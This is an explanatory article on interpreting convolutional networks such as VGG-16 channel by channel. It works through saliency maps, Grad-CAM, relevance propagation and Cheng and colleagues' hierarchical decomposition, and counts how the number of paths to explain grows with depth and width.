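# Explaining deep convolutional networks channel by channel, and why it does not scale

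## What does it mean to explain a convolutional network channel by channel?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into scores, one for each category it can recognise. It does this in a sequence of layers, each working on the numbers from the layer before it. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each layer does, by adjusting millions of weights until the scores are right on labelled photographs. A person who inspects the finished network can see these weights but finds very little that explains the scores.

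Each layer consists of parallel outputs called channels, and the network computes each channel from the channels one layer down. One way to explain the score for "person" is therefore to work channel by channel, finding the channels in the last convolutional layer that produced the score, then the channels that produced each of those, and so on down to the pixels.

### What a channel is

A convolution slides a small grid of weights across a larger grid of numbers. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. (*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that this is strictly a cross-correlation, though the field calls it a convolution.) When the input has several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a colour photograph, the filter has a separate grid of weights for each channel, and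 the layer adds the results together.

An example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* has two input channels and one output channel. Channel A is a 3×3 grid with the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8. Channel B has the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. The filter's weights for A have the rows 0 1 and 2 3, and its weights for B have the rows 1 2 and 3 4. In the top left corner, A gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 and B gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, which add up to 56. A 2×2 filter fits into a 3×3 grid in four positions, so there are four such sums.

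| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From channel A | 19 | 25 | 37 | 43 |
| From channel B | 37 | 47 | 67 | 77 |
| Sum | 56 | 72 | 104 | 120 |
| With a bias of −80 | −24 | −8 | 24 | 40 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 24 | 40 |

The last two rows extend the textbook's example. A convolutional layer normally adds a constant, the bias, to every sum. It then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The bottom row is the output channel's feature map for this input, the grid of values the channel takes across positions. Any single entry, such as the 40, is a located feature. A second filter with different weights would produce a second channel from the same input.

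One might hope to split a channel into lower channels because its value is a plain sum whenever the ReLU lets it through. The 40, for example, is 43 from A plus 77 from B plus the bias of −80. Each lower channel can then be credited with the amount it adds, called its contribution. But the bias belongs to neither A nor B, and where the ReLU outputs zero, there is no positive value to divide between them.

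A channel's weights determine what it responds to. With the weights 1 and −1 side by side, the textbook's convolution gives 1 where white turns to black from left to right, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal. A ReLU would change the −1 to 0, so the channel would respond only to vertical edges where white turns to black. Real filters are rarely this simple. Training makes channels useful jointly, so an edge may correspond to a combination of several channels rather than to any single one.

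### VGG-16

The running example is VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Simonyan and Zisserman built it at Oxford's Visual Geometry Group to find out how much depth helps, and described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Its regular design makes counting easy. Every filter covers 3×3 positions, every convolution keeps the height and width of its input, and a ReLU follows each one. Five max-pooling steps each halve the height and width by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block.

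A run of layers with the same resolution is a stage. VGG-16 has five, with 13 convolutional layers between them.

| Stage | Layers | Channels in each layer | Size of each feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv1_1, conv1_2 | 64, 64 | 224×224 |
| 2 | conv2_1, conv2_2 | 128, 128 | 112×112 |
| 3 | conv3_1 to conv3_3 | 256, 256, 256 | 56×56 |
| 4 | conv4_1 to conv4_3 | 512, 512, 512 | 28×28 |
| 5 | conv5_1 to conv5_3 | 512, 512, 512 | 14×14 |

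Three fully connected layers follow the fifth stage. Each unit in them takes input from every value in the layer before it. The layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, and the outputs of the last 1,000 are the category scores.

A filter in conv1_1 has 27 weights, nine for each colour. A filter in conv5_3 has 4,608, nine for each of the 512 channels of conv5_2. The higher filter also covers far more of the photograph. One 3×3 layer covers 3×3 pixels, two in a row cover 5×5, three cover 7×7, and each pooling step enlarges the area further. So a channel in the first layer can only depend on something tiny, like an edge or a spot of colour, while a channel in stage 5 can depend on a whole face.

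### Two different questions about a channel

Someone who asks what a channel does may want to know what kind of image activates it in general, or what it did for one particular photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, calls work on the first question feature visualisation and work on the second attribution. It notes that the terminology was unsettled and that some authors used "feature visualization" for attribution.

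Explaining a decision by the most active channel can miss the part of the image that most affects the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's output changed. In one photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel.

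To make a feature visualisation, one can search for the image that the channel responds to most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, writes the problem as

x* = arg max a(x)

where x runs over images and a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit. For a channel, the quantity to maximise takes in its values at all positions. The usual procedure starts from random noise, computes for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the activation, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Left to itself this tends to end in a high-frequency pattern that excites the channel and looks like nothing at all. Researchers therefore blur the image as they go, or shift and rotate it at random between steps, or penalise extreme pixel values.

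The alternative is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the channel most. These real images are easy to recognise, but they can also mislead. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues describe a channel they called a dog-face channel based on its nine most activating photographs. It also responded to flowers on a blanket, though none of the nine photographs contained a flower. The optimised images gave a partial hint of the flowers. Some channels respond to several unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so a single label for them is doubtful.

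An attribution picture starts from a photograph and a score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the simplest classifier, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight indicates how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not like that, but close to any given photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it:

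S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here S is the score for the class, and w holds the rate at which the score changes with each colour value of each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all of w. Taking the largest absolute value in w among the three colours at each pixel gives a saliency map, in which the pixels that most influence the score are bright. The map is specific to this photograph and this class. The same paper also contains optimised images of whole classes, which do not correspond to any particular photograph.

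Zeiler and Fergus addressed the attribution question more directly by covering part of the image with a grey square and measuring how the network's output changed. When they covered a Pomeranian's face but left its ball visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". This method requires running the network again for every position of the square.

### From edges to objects

The expectation that a network detects simple patterns first and combines them into complicated ones has a precedent in biology. From 1959 onwards, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of animals and found that its lower levels respond to edges and similar shapes. It is easy to check whether the first layer of an artificial network does the same, because its weights apply directly to the pixels and can be displayed as small images. Higher layers are harder to check because their weights apply to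 other channels.

To deal with this, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the search for a maximally exciting image in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Their networks had three hidden layers, were not convolutional, and learned from handwritten digits and from patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. They started the search nine times from different noise and mostly arrived at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because such a search can have more than one answer.

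Their report also discusses an older method that comes close to channel-by-channel explanation. In 2008, Lee and colleagues described a second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it, each weighted by its connection. A year later they extended this to a third layer. Erhan and colleagues found the method simple and efficient but saw three problems. It was unclear how many filters to keep (they chose 100 and called the choice subjective). Keeping only a few strong filters could mislead, because it ignores the rest of the layer. Adding filters together also skips the nonlinear step between layers. The first two problems apply to any explanation that keeps the strongest parts and drops the rest.

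Zeiler and Fergus applied this kind of inspection to an eight-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They chose one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse until they reached pixels. The result shows which structures in a photograph caused that activation. They did this for a random selection of channels, using each channel's nine strongest activations across a set of photographs. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and channels in the third responded to textures such as mesh. Channels in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and channels in the fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses.

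This is the usual evidence for the sequence of edges, textures, parts and objects, but it is more suggestive than conclusive because the labels are the researchers' interpretations of nine pictures per channel. Those interpretations can be wrong. For example, the nine photographs for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background. Still, the pictures exposed faults in the first two layers of an earlier network, and Zeiler and Fergus improved accuracy by using smaller filters and a smaller step between positions.

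Two years later, Yosinski and colleagues released software that displays every channel live while a person moves objects in front of a webcam. The fifth layer of their network had 256 channels of 13×13 values, which they tiled into one picture. Channel 151 responded to human faces and to the faces of a cat and a lion. ImageNet has no category for faces, but the network apparently learned to detect them because they help it recognize other categories.

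All of this is early work on networks shallower than VGG-16, and it describes the layers one at a time. A viewer of the webcam display can see that a face channel is active and that many channels in the layer below are too, but the display doesn't show which of those produced the face response.

### The recursion

*Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains VGG-16 by linking its layers. In the paper's example, the network classifies a photograph as "person". The method splits the score for "person" among the channels of conv5_3, and the largest contributions include evidence for a face and for a hand. It then splits the face response among channels lower down, as if that response were itself a decision, and gets an eye, a nose and a lower jaw. It splits the eye response in the same way, and so on to the lowest layer, where mostly edges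 and blobs remain.

To explain a located feature, we find the channels below that contributed most to it and the position in each where the contribution was greatest. We then explain the features at those positions in the same way. Doing this for every channel produces far more pictures than anyone could look at, and Cheng and colleagues follow only a few branches.

Each step needs both kinds of picture. Attribution selects channels but identifies them only by number. The top three for "person", for example, were channels 389, 277 and 259. A person has to look at a picture of what each channel picked up and describe it with a word such as "face". If the word is wrong, that step of the explanation is wrong, even if the attribution was calculated correctly.

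### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map takes a single backward pass, which is so much less computation than the tree needs that one may wonder why anyone would use the tree. For the photograph of the person, the map would presumably be bright around the face and the hand.

The map shows each pixel's total influence on the score, but not which channels carried that influence. The backward pass computes the total using the chain rule, by summing over every path from the pixel through the channels to the score. A pixel at the corner of an eye may be bright because an eye channel fed a face channel, or because a skin-texture channel fed the score by another path. The map can look the same in both cases. Paths with opposite effects can also cancel, leaving the pixel dark even though several channels responded to it.

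Grad-CAM, a widely known method from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, comes closer to the channels before it loses them too. It works at the last convolutional layer, on the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on. For each channel k it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions, which gives a weight αₖ for how much that channel matters to the class. The heat map is then

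L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

For VGG-16, Grad-CAM adds 512 weighted feature maps into a single 14×14 grid. This grid distinguishes classes better than pixel gradients do. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the fine-grained gradient pictures for the two classes were nearly identical, while Grad-CAM marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". But they concede that the coarse map does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, so they multiply it by a fine-grained pixel picture, which makes stripes and pointed ears stand out. Viewers will readily conclude that the network has something like a stripe detector and that it raised the score for "tiger cat". That may well be true, but they can't check it from either picture, because neither shows individual channels.

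Cheng and colleagues keep the separate maps that Grad-CAM adds together, because they need to know which channel to split next. They also object to methods that score intermediate channels one at a time against the final decision. Such a method might find that an eye channel and a face channel both mattered for "person", but it would not show whether the eye was part of the evidence for the face or affected the decision through some other channel.

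## How does the number of visualisations grow with depth and width?

We can split a score into channels, and each channel into channels in lower layers. A single branch is easy enough to follow, but the number of branches makes the full explanation difficult. In a small network, we can count the branches by hand.

### A network of three layers and four channels

A small network might have three convolutional layers with four channels each, and only one position in every feature map, so that each channel is a single number. The top channels are T1 to T4, the middle ones M1 to M4 and the bottom ones B1 to B4. Each top or middle channel takes input from all four channels in the layer directly below.

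Splitting the score gives four pictures, one for each top channel. Splitting T1 gives four more, which show what M1, M2, M3 and M4 each contributed to T1. The other three top channels also give four each, so the middle level has 16 pictures. Each of those splits into four again, which makes 64 at the bottom and 84 in all. Each picture at the bottom corresponds to a different path from the score, such as the one through T2 and M4 to B1, so the network has 64 paths.

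The network is much smaller than this tree. It has 12 channels, with 16 linked pairs between the top and middle layers and 16 between the middle and bottom layers. If we draw each channel once, with a line for each linked pair, we get the channel graph, which fits easily on a page. In the decomposition tree, B1 appears 16 times, once for each path to it from the score.

The same reasoning works for L layers of C channels, or LC channels in total. Each of the L−1 gaps between neighbouring layers has C² linked pairs, so there are (L−1)C² pairs. A path includes one of the C channels in each layer, so there are Cᴸ paths. The whole tree has C + C² + … + Cᴸ pictures, and in a wide network the last term accounts for nearly all of them.

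| | Formula | 3 layers of 4 | Width doubled to 8 | A fourth layer of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | LC | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Linked pairs | (L−1)C² | 32 | 128 | 48 |
| Paths | Cᴸ | 64 | 512 | 256 |

Doubling the width doubles the channels, quadruples the linked pairs and multiplies the paths by 2ᴸ. An extra layer adds C channels and C² linked pairs, and multiplies the paths by C. With 512 channels per layer, each extra layer makes the tree about 512 times larger.

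Depth does most of the damage. Twelve channels in a single layer give 12 paths, two layers of six give 36, and three layers of four give 64. (The count peaks at 81, with four layers of three, because very narrow layers leave too few choices. Image classifiers are nowhere near that narrow.)

### The counts for VGG-16

VGG-16's layers differ in width, so we add and multiply the actual widths instead of using one C. The table covers the 13 convolutional layers, and we calculated all its figures from the network's widths and map sizes. The linked pairs in each row are between each layer in that stage and the layer directly below it, excluding the photograph's three colour channels.

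| Stage | Channels | Linked pairs | Located features per image | Factor in the number of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 4,096 | 6,422,528 | 64² = 2¹² |
| 2 | 256 | 24,576 | 3,211,264 | 128² = 2¹⁴ |
| 3 | 768 | 163,840 | 2,408,448 | 256³ = 2²⁴ |
| 4 | 1,536 | 655,360 | 1,204,224 | 512³ = 2²⁷ |
| 5 | 1,536 | 786,432 | 301,056 | 512³ = 2²⁷ |
| Total | 4,224 | 1,634,304 | 13,547,520 | 2¹⁰⁴ ≈ 2.0×10³¹ |

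The values in the last column are so large only because they are products across layers, while the values in the other columns are sums. If the same 4,224 channels were split into two layers of 2,112, there would be about 4.5 million paths.

The count of 2¹⁰⁴ leaves out the fully connected layers, because we treat the step from the class score to conv5_3 as a single split. Including the two hidden fully connected layers, with 4,096 units each, would multiply the count by 2²⁴ and give 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4×10³⁸. We also follow only the position that contributed most in each channel. A 3×3 filter covers nine positions, and following all of them through the twelve steps from conv5_3 to conv1_1 would multiply the count by up to 9¹², about 280 billion.

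However, many channels need no visualisation for a given photograph because a ReLU has set them to zero, so they contribute nothing. If only one channel in ten contributed at every layer, the tree would be 10¹³ times smaller over thirteen layers, but it would still have about 2×10¹⁸ paths. One in ten is probably too low for the lower layers. When Cheng and colleagues split features of conv2_2 among the channels of conv1_2, nearly all of those channels contributed positively. In conv5_3, a much smaller proportion of the channels contributed positively to the final decision.

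Cheng and colleagues give the number of paths as their reason for following only the few strongest channels at each step. In their January 2022 preprint, they correctly write this number as 512³×512³×256³×128²×64², but give its value as about 2.5×10²². The exponents of two add up to 27 + 27 + 24 + 14 + 12 = 104, so the product is 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2×10³¹, and the printed value is too small by a factor of about 800 million. They published a journal version in January 2023, and their project page mentions no correction.

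The slip does not affect their argument, because nobody could read a tree of either size. A person who looked at one picture a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 2×10¹⁷ years for the printed number of pictures and about 1.7×10²⁶ years for the correct number. Both are far longer than the age of the universe.

### Why the tree is so much larger than the network

The tree contains the same things many times, so the figure of 2×10³¹ doesn't mean that VGG-16 is too complicated for anyone ever to understand.

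The convolutional layers have 14,710,464 weights, made up of nine for each linked pair of channels and 1,728 that connect the first layer to the image's colours. They produce 13,547,520 located features for a given photograph. Every path in the tree passes through 13 of those features, so the paths differ only in how they combine them. A channel in conv5_3 appears in the tree once, a channel in conv5_2 appears 512 times, and a channel in conv1_1 appears 2⁹⁸ times, or about 3×10²⁹.

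Whether the repeated pictures are identical depends on what they show. Feature visualisations are identical, because what a channel responds to in general doesn't depend on how we reached it. But the pictures in the tree of Cheng and colleagues are attributions. Each one maps what a particular channel contributed to a feature at a particular location in a higher layer, so the eye channel has one picture for its contribution to the face channel and a different one for its contribution to a skin-texture channel.

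Even these maps repeat after one more step. Cheng and colleagues split a located feature by multiplying each value below it by the rate at which the feature changes with that value. The calculation uses nothing from higher layers. So if the face channel and the skin-texture channel both lead to the same eye feature at the same position, the pictures of the edges below it, and of everything further down, are the same on both branches.

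In the toy network, this leaves 36 distinct pictures out of the 84 in the tree. The four at the top and the 16 in the middle are all distinct, but only 16 of the 64 at the bottom are, because B1's contribution to M1 is the same whichever top channel led to M1.

In VGG-16, we count the distinct maps for each layer by multiplying its located features by the number of channels in the layer below. Conv5_3, for example, has 512×14×14 = 100,352 located features, and each has a map for each of the 512 channels of conv5_2, which makes 51,380,224 maps. The total over the twelve pairs of neighbouring layers is 1,695,547,392. A tree for one photograph can contain at most this many distinct maps, plus the 512 maps for the class score. On average, the full tree would show each distinct map more than 10²² times.

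So the number of pictures it takes to explain the network depends on what the person wants to know. The times below again assume one picture a minute and working years of 250 eight-hour days. They are only an illustration, since some pictures take a second to understand and others remain puzzling after an hour.

| What we count | Number in VGG-16 | The question it answers | Time to look at all of them |
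|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 4,224 | What does each channel respond to in general? | 9 working days |
| Linked pairs | 1,634,304 | How does each channel use each channel directly below it? | 14 years |
| Located features | 13,547,520 | What did the network detect in this photograph, and where? | 113 years |
| Distinct maps | about 1.7 billion | What did each of those detections rest on? | 14,000 years |
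| Paths | about 2.0×10³¹ | By which routes did the evidence reach the score? | 1.7×10²⁶ years |

The first two rows are about the network in general, so a person would have to do that work only once, but they would have to repeat the work in the other three rows for every photograph.

Only the first row is realistic for one person, and only if one picture per channel is enough. In *Disadvantages*, Molnar already considers the more than 5,000 channels of another classifier, Inception V1, too many to look at. A large, patient team might manage the linked pairs. A catalogue of all 4,224 channels still would not show which channels contributed to which others for a particular photograph.

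The number of paths matters only to someone who wants to see every path separately. Even then, if a path's share of the score is the product of the values along its links, they can calculate any path's share from those values, so a list of all the paths would add no new information.

### Why the computer can cope with all the paths

The backward pass that computes a saliency map sums over every path in a fraction of a second because the computer doesn't go through the paths one at a time.

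In the toy network, let uₖ be the rate at which the score changes with top channel k. Let wₖⱼ be the rate at which top channel k changes with middle channel j, and vⱼᵢ the rate at which middle channel j changes with bottom channel i. The influence of bottom channel i along one path is the product uₖwₖⱼvⱼᵢ. Its total influence is the sum over all the paths that end in it:

Σⱼ Σₖ uₖwₖⱼvⱼᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₖ uₖwₖⱼ) vⱼᵢ

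The bracket on the right is the total influence of middle channel j on the score. It doesn't depend on i, so the computer calculates it once and uses it for all four bottom channels. Calculating each path separately would take two multiplications for each of the 64 paths, or 128 in total. Using the brackets takes 16 multiplications for the middle layer and 16 for the bottom layer, one for each linked pair of channels.

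This is backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the changes to the weights during training. With L layers of C channels, the number of multiplications falls from (L−1)Cᴸ to (L−1)C². The work therefore grows with the number of links in the channel graph, not the number of paths. In VGG-16, each link has nine weights that are applied at many positions, so one pass takes roughly 15 billion multiplications, which is very little work for a graphics card. Cheng and colleagues needed about 50 milliseconds to calculate channel contributions with a backward pass, and about 10 seconds to remove the channels one by one and measure the drop in the score.

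The path products and their sum are exact only for very small changes to the photograph. A ReLU that outputs zero blocks every path through it, and which ReLUs output zero depends on the photograph. If we removed a channel, some ReLUs higher up might switch on or off, and the remaining paths would no longer have the influence we calculated for them.

These sums also remove information about the separate routes from a saliency map. If bottom channel B1 influences the score by +5 through M1 and by −4 through M2, the sum is 1, the same as for a single influence of 1 through M3.

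Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, saves work in the same way. It distributes the score itself rather than rates of change. The method starts with the whole score as "relevance" at the output and passes it down layer by layer. In the simplest version of its rule, the relevance of a channel goes to the channels below in proportion to what each of them added to its value:

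Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwₖⱼ / Σₘ aₘwₖₘ) Rₖ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of lower channel j, aⱼ is its value, and wₖⱼ is now the weight connecting it to higher channel k. The fraction is the lower channel's share of the higher channel's value. If a face channel has a relevance of 12, and an eye channel added 3 to its value while a nose channel added 1, the eye channel gets a relevance of 9 and the nose channel gets 3. If there are no biases, the relevances in each layer add up to the original score.

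If the eye channel also gets 2 from a skin-texture channel, the method adds this to the 9 and passes 11 on to the edges below. At the bottom, it produces a single map of the pixels. Cheng and colleagues object that the importance of different channels is "coupled" in this process, so the map explains the network's behaviour as a whole but does not show the hierarchy of face, eye and edge.

This is a fair description of the map, but the method does not have to discard anything. A program could store the 9 and the 2 before adding them. If it did so for every located feature and every channel below, a person would again have 1.7 billion maps to look at, which would take 14,000 working years. The computer would produce them in six days if it took 50 milliseconds to split each of the about 10.3 million located features above conv1_1.

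Faster computation does not make the tree easier to read. A person or program still has to decide which amounts to show separately and which to add together, and every addition hides some routes.

### Skip connections

In VGG-16 every path passes through all 13 convolutional layers. Many later networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. The best-known kind is the residual network. It consists of modules, each with a few layers, and the output of a module is what its layers compute plus the input they started from:

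yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) + yᵢ₋₁

For two modules, writing this out gives

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a residual network with two modules, a signal can skip both, go through only the first or only the second, or go through both. That makes four paths, and each further module doubles the number, so n modules have 2ⁿ paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed this view of residual networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*.

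Veit and colleagues count paths by which modules a signal enters, ignoring which channels it uses inside them, so their paths differ from those in the decomposition tree. By their count, VGG-16 has exactly one path, since no signal can skip a layer. They point out that an ordinary network could also be unravelled neuron by neuron, and that all its paths would then be equally long. The 2¹⁰⁴ paths of VGG-16 are counted in this second way, but with channels in place of neurons.

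Their main experiments used a residual network with 110 layers in 54 modules, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network has 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 1.8×10¹⁶. More than 95% of these pass through 19 to 35 modules, for the same reason that 54 coin tosses usually give about 27 heads.

To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the first layer along paths of each length. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole trained network. For the backward pass, they picked k modules at random, sent the gradient only through the layers of those modules, and used only the skip connections in the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules it passed through. When they multiplied the gradient for each path length by the number of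 paths of that length, almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

They then retrained the network from scratch, using a random 23 of its 54 modules in each batch, so that the paths in training were mostly short. The retrained network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that training does not need the long paths.

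Explaining a residual network by its short paths alone would still involve about 80 trillion paths (0.45% of 2⁵⁴), before counting channels. The experiment also measured gradients for training, which are not the same as contributions to the score for a particular photograph. Veit and colleagues note that data generally flows along all the paths.

The results of removing modules from the trained network are more relevant to explanation. Removing one module blocks half of the paths, but for most modules this made no noticeable difference to the error. In a 15-layer VGG-type network, removing any one layer reduced performance to chance. Removing ten modules from the residual network leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million, which is another slip), and raised the error from 6% to around 20%. Guessing among ten categories would give an error of 90%. The paths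 apparently don't depend on each other very much, so a person could perhaps ignore many of them and still have a rough account of what the network does.

Later papers mostly accept this picture, with some changes. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) put ten residual functions side by side in each module. The resulting network had only 14 layers but as many parameters as a 110-layer one. Its error was 6.42%, against 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of the deeper network. This fits the idea that many short paths can replace a few long ones, although two equally accurate networks can work differently. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the collection of paths is dynamic rather than fixed, and that such networks keep the advantage of depth. If so, the range of 5 to 17 modules may not hold for other networks or other stages of training. *On residual network depth* (2025) uses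 jets, a generalisation of Taylor series, to separate what different paths contribute to a prediction, but someone still has to choose which paths to examine.

The effect of skip connections on the number of paths depends on whether we count paths through modules or through channels. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) compares a block of two ordinary layers with a residual block of the same size. The ordinary block has one path of length 2. The residual block also has a path of length 0, so its average path length, which the paper calls effective depth, is 1. Now suppose that each layer has 64 channels. A signal that starts in one channel has 64×64 = 4,096 paths through the two layers and one path that skips them. If we average over all these paths, the effective depth is almost exactly 2, the value for the ordinary block.

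Over 54 such modules, the skip connections would increase the number of channel paths by only about 1.3%. Nearly all paths would be long, and only about one in 10¹²⁰ would pass through 17 modules or fewer. If the gradients behaved as they did in Veit and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the influence on training would come through these shorter paths. The number of paths is therefore a very poor guide to which parts of the network are worth looking at, although it is a good measure of how much there would be to inspect.

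## Can the tree be cut down to a size a person can read?

Cheng and colleagues designed their method so that a person could read the result. It goes from the score down to the edges, following only a few channels at each step and skipping more than half the layers. With the settings in their main example, the tree shrinks from about 2×10³¹ paths to 363 pictures. How well those pictures explain the decision depends on how accurately each step measures a channel's contribution and how much the omitted channels contribute to the decision.

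### Splitting one feature

The method repeats a single step, which the paper calls gradient-based activation propagation, or gAP. The step starts from one number f. This can be the score for a class, before the network converts scores into probabilities, or a located feature in any layer. Let Fₖ be the feature map of channel k in a lower layer. One backward pass from f gives the gradient at every position in that layer:

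Gₖ(x, y) = ∂f / ∂Fₖ(x, y)

This is the rate at which f changes with the value of channel k at position (x, y). Multiplying it by the value itself gives an activation map, which shows how much each position contributed to f:

Aₖ(x, y) = Gₖ(x, y) × Fₖ(x, y)

The channel's contribution is the average of this map over all its Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ Aₖ(x, y)

The program ranks the channels by αₖ and keeps the strongest. In each of those it finds the position where the activation map peaks:

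(x̂, ŷ) = arg max Aₖ(x, y)

The located feature at the peak becomes the new f, and the step starts again one level down.

We can try this on the small filter with two input channels, A and B, whose output in the bottom right corner was 40. Between neighbouring layers, the gradients are the filter's weights.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Values under the filter | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 8, 9 |
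| Gradients | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Products | 0, 5, 14, 24 | 5, 12, 24, 36 |
| Sum of the products | 43 | 77 |
| Contribution (sum divided by 9 positions) | 4.8 | 8.6 |

B contributed more than A. B's peak is in the bottom right corner, so the next step would explain the 9 there. But that position supplied only 36 of B's 77, and A's peak supplied only 24 of A's 43. Following the peaks accounts for 60 out of 120, or half. In a photograph, the contribution of a channel that responds to both of a person's eyes includes both responses, but the next step explains only the stronger one.

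An activation map is a coarse grid, and few people would recognise an eye in it. Cheng and colleagues therefore draw each selected feature with guided backpropagation, a backward pass from the feature to the pixels that is separate from the calculation that ranks the channels. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), guided backpropagation sets a unit to zero if it had a negative activation in the forward pass or gets a negative contribution in the backward pass. The result is a sharp picture of only the pixels that raised the feature.

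Cheng and colleagues prove that the activation maps of all channels add up to the Grad-CAM heat map, but only for a network that averages each feature map before it computes the class scores. In such a network the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map, so averaging the gradient first, as Grad-CAM does, doesn't change the result. The fully connected layers of VGG-16 give each position its own weight, so in that network the sum can differ from the heat map.

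### What the gradient leaves out

The formulas treat a positive feature as a weighted sum of the values below it, with no bias. In the example, the products add up to 120, but the feature is 40 because the sum omits the bias of −80.

The bias affects whether the feature needs both channels. With a bias of −80, it needs both A and B, because 43 − 80 and 77 − 80 are negative and the ReLU would turn either into zero. With a bias of 0, either channel alone would activate the feature. The method gives the same 43 and 77 in both cases, so a person who finds an eye and a nose below a face can't tell from the tree whether the face feature needs both or would respond to one of them.

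Some methods do account for the bias. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018) divides the output of every layer into a part due to a chosen group of inputs and a part due to everything else, and the two parts always add up to the actual output. It splits the bias between them in proportion to their sizes. A would get −28.7 of the −80 and B would get −51.3, leaving 14.3 for A and 25.7 for B, which add up to 40. But A's share is 36% either way, so the ranking stays the same. The missing bias may not matter much to someone who only wants the few strongest channels.

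ReLUs are harder to deal with, because the tree usually jumps from one stage to the next, with several ReLUs and a max-pooling step in between. A ReLU that is off for this photograph blocks the gradient, even if removing a channel below would switch it on.

Suppose a skipped channel M has the value ReLU(6 − B), and B is 10. M is then zero and passes no gradient, so B gets no attribution for its effect through M. But B is keeping M at zero, and if we removed B, M would rise to 6 and f might change a lot.

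Max-pooling has a similar effect. Simonyan and colleagues worked out that it passes the gradient only to the position with the largest value in each pooling window. A located feature in conv5_3 depends on a 14×14 area of conv4_3, or 196 positions. The pooling step between the two layers blocks the gradient at three of every four positions, so at most 49 can receive any gradient.

### The two cuts

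To make the tree smaller, Cheng and colleagues keep only the N channels with the largest contributions at each step, with N = 3 in their main example. They also use only the last convolutional layer of each stage, so the tree goes from the score to conv5_3, conv4_3, conv3_3, conv2_2 and conv1_2. Both cuts are necessary, as the counts show. The times are again calculated at one picture a minute, eight hours a day.

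| Cut | Calculation | What remains | Time to look at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages only | 512×512×256×128×64 = 2³⁹ | about 550 billion paths | 4.6 million years |
| Top 3 only | 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3¹³ | 2,391,483 pictures | 20 years |
| Both | 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 | 363 pictures | 6 hours |

The stage cut hides eight layers, which contain 2,752 of the 4,224 channels. The hidden channels still affect the numbers, because the gradient passes through them. A channel in conv5_3 connects to one in conv4_3 through 512×512 = 262,144 routes via conv5_2 and conv5_1, and the method sums their effects. Routes with opposite effects can cancel, as in a saliency map, and the tree would then show no connection.

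The tree keeps only the top few channels because contributions are long-tailed. Cheng and colleagues plotted the contribution of every channel in the five layers and found that a few channels account for most of the total. The proportion of important channels is smallest in the highest layers. Three channels may therefore summarize conv5_3 reasonably well, but they are a poorer summary of conv1_2, where nearly all 64 channels contribute. As the lowest level of the tree, conv1_2 also has 243 of the 363 pictures.

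The losses compound at each step. If the top three channels carried 80% of the contributions at every step, five steps would leave 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they carried half, about 3% would be left. These percentages are only illustrations, and they ignore the further loss from following just the peak position.

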